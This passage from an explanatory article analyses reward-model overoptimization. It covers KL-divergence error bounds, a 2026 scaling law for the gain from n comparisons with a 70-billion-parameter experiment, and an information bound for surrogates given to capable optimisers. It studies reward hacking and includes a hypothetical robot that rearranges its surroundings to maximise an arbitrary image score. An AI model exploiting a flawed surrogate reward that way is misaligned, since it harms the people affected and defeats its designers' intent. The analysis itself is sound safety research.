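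An example by Wahi shows that a policy further from the reference can have a smaller error than a closer one. All three responses in the example have true reward 0, but the surrogate gives the second a score of 1.

| Policy | Probabilities | KL divergence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Near | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |
| Far | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |

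The bound σ√(2K) limits the worst error at a given distance. It does not rank two policies by their error, because the error also depends on the direction each policy has moved.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the measurements to methods such as DPO. It reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the win rate judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well.

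### A limit on the gain from n comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law for the missing dependence on n. In its model there are a very large number of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so σ now describes the true reward and not the error. For a given question, each response is a suitable answer with probability p, independently of everything else. The company has the results of n pairwise comparisons, and it chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the question. The reference policy picks suitable answers without regard to reward, so its average true reward is μ.

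For any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within the budget K, the gain in average true reward is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pn) } ).

The part with K follows from applying the entropy inequality to g = t(r − μ). The chosen response is independent of the rewards under the reference policy, so E_π₀[exp(g)] is at most exp(t²σ²/2), and the earlier calculation gives σ√(2K).

For the other part, note that n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses. Given everything the company knows, any other response has an average reward of μ, so choosing it gains nothing. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of r − μ among the suitable responses that appear in the comparisons, or zero if that is larger. On average there are at most 2pn such responses, so for any t > 0

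exp(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pn · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing the best t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pn)). This is the same argument used for the largest of |Π| errors, applied here to bound how good the best known response can be. The bound does not depend on how the company trains its reward model, and it also holds for noisy comparisons.

The probability p measures how much a comparison made for one question helps with another. If p is 1, every response suits every question. If p is 0.000001, 10,000 comparisons contain on average 0.02 responses that suit a new question, and the gain is at most 0.2σ. The limits for p = 0.01 are as follows.

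| Comparisons | ln(1 + 2pn) | Gain at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

The middle column also gives the largest useful KL budget according to the bound. With 10,000 comparisons, a budget above 5.3 doesn't raise the limit.

To show that gains of this order are possible, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2n) responses and compare every pair of them once, which takes at most n comparisons. Without noise, this reveals their complete ranking. A new question makes about p√(2n) of them suitable, and the reference policy chooses among these at random. The improved policy draws e^K of the suitable ones at random (or all of them, if there are fewer) and returns the highest-ranked. Its divergence is at most K, because it selects one response from at most e^K. When both K and p√(2n) are large, its gain is close to

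σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(p√(2n)) } ).

With noisy comparisons, the policy ranks each response by its share of wins, and the loss from ranking errors disappears as n grows. For budgets below ln 2, the policy draws two responses and only slightly favours the better one.

Aouad and colleagues describe the two limits as within a factor of √2 of each other. This is true for large n if p is fixed, because ln √n is half of ln n, but not if p shrinks as n grows. The factor can also be larger at realistic sample sizes. With p = 0.01 and a million comparisons, about 14 of the ranked responses suit a question. The best of 14 gains about 1.7σ, while the upper limit is 4.5σ.

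The theory also does not explain why Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall. The surrogate in the construction is the average true reward of each response given the comparisons, so any policy's surrogate reward matches its true reward on average, and a larger budget can't lower the true reward. The model predicts that the gain levels off, and a decline would require a surrogate with systematic errors.

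### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter scorer

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a larger version of the 2022 set-up. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the surrogates were reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, each with 600 responses split into 300 pairs. They varied the training set from two prompts to all 1,000, which gave 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

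They tested on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They applied best-of-N with many values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average true reward across those values. They also weighted each prompt's responses in proportion to exp(r̂/β), which imitates the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

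They then fitted curves of the form A + B·f(n) to the peak rewards of ten reward models trained on different amounts of data. The table gives the share of the variation (R²) that each choice of f explains.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(ln n) | ln n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
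| 0.6 billion | noisy | weighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | weighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to n or √n, but they hardly distinguish √(ln n) from ln n. For the smallest reward model the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels ln n fits slightly better. Statistical tests favour √(ln n) for the two larger reward models with exact labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where a straight line in ln n can follow √(ln n) to within about 2% of its total rise.

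Aouad and colleagues used no human labels in the experiment. They also did not train a language model against the surrogates, so the experiment does not show what happens when reinforcement learning changes the model itself. They increased n by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curves may therefore reflect the benefit of more varied prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts could have a different effect.

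The experiment also departs from the model. In the model, comparing separate pairs shows only which response in each pair is better. The better of two responses averages 0.56σ above the mean, so the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs there were. The test responses were also new, whereas the model assumes that nothing can be known about a response that appears in no comparison. Any gain on them must come from the reward models generalising, which the theory leaves out. The experiment therefore supports the law's logarithmic shape more strongly than the theory's explanation for it.

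### Why the gain grows slowly while the error falls quickly

The maximum-likelihood bound on a reward model's error is of order √(ln|R|/n), so going from 10,000 to a million comparisons divides it by ten. In the model of Aouad and colleagues with p = 0.01, the same increase raises the limit on the gain only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ. Doubling the limit from 3.3σ would take about 80 billion comparisons.

The two results make opposite assumptions about what one comparison shows about other responses. In a class of |R| reward functions, each function scores every response, so evidence against a function counts against all its scores. Once the comparisons have identified the right function, the company knows the reward of every response, including those nobody has compared, and only the KL budget limits the gain. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a comparison is informative only about the responses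 it links to others in the data. More comparisons let the company choose among more responses whose rewards it knows, but the gain grows slowly because the best of M normal draws rises only as √(2 ln M).

The error bound limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one, while the gain bound limits how much any policy can improve on the reference. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), even when the rewards are known perfectly.

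### What a surrogate must contain for a capable optimiser

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a surrogate without any information does no harm, because all responses are equally good on average. Such a surrogate does harm in the setting of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), where an agent knows its environment perfectly and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest surrogate reward. Most possible outcomes are nearly worthless, while a policy that uses no information does little damage. For instance, an untrained robot falls over and lies still. A highly capable robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange its surroundings until the images scored well, and people would probably dislike the result.

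Let V₀ be the average true reward of the best policy that uses no information, and V̄ the average from optimising a surrogate that contains none. V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. Let V† be a safety threshold between the two. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. To reach V† on average, the surrogate must then contain at least

(1/p_att) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + s/2 )

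bits of information about the true reward. Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the uninformative surrogate, and the divergence is between two coin tosses with the given probabilities of heads. The *attainability* p_att is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that an agent trying to bring about that outcome succeeds, averaged over the environments it might face.

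With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + s/2 = 0.01, the second factor is 2.3 bits. If p_att is one in a million, the surrogate needs at least 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each comparison supplies at most one bit.

The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome has a true reward of 1 or 0 and the outcomes fall into 1/p_att groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable. Whoever builds the surrogate does not know which one, so to reach an average true reward of 0.5, the outcome the surrogate scores highest must have reward 1 in at least half of the groups. Without information about the true reward, it would do so in only 1% of them. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information for each group, since the rewards are independent.

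Independence is again the critical assumption. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters, with the same reward throughout a cluster and independent rewards between clusters. The probability that a cluster is attainable then replaces p_att. They argue that this may make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But if a cluster held a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent could attain at least one of them 63% of the time, and the lower bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 4. The information a capable optimiser needs therefore depends heavily on how rewards and attainability vary between similar outcomes, which the theorem takes as given.

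A surrogate with little information can still be useful to an optimiser that stays near a safe starting point. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the surrogate minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a surrogate with at most that much information and a penalty strength for which the average true reward is above V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. The theorem does not give a method for finding the right penalty strength.
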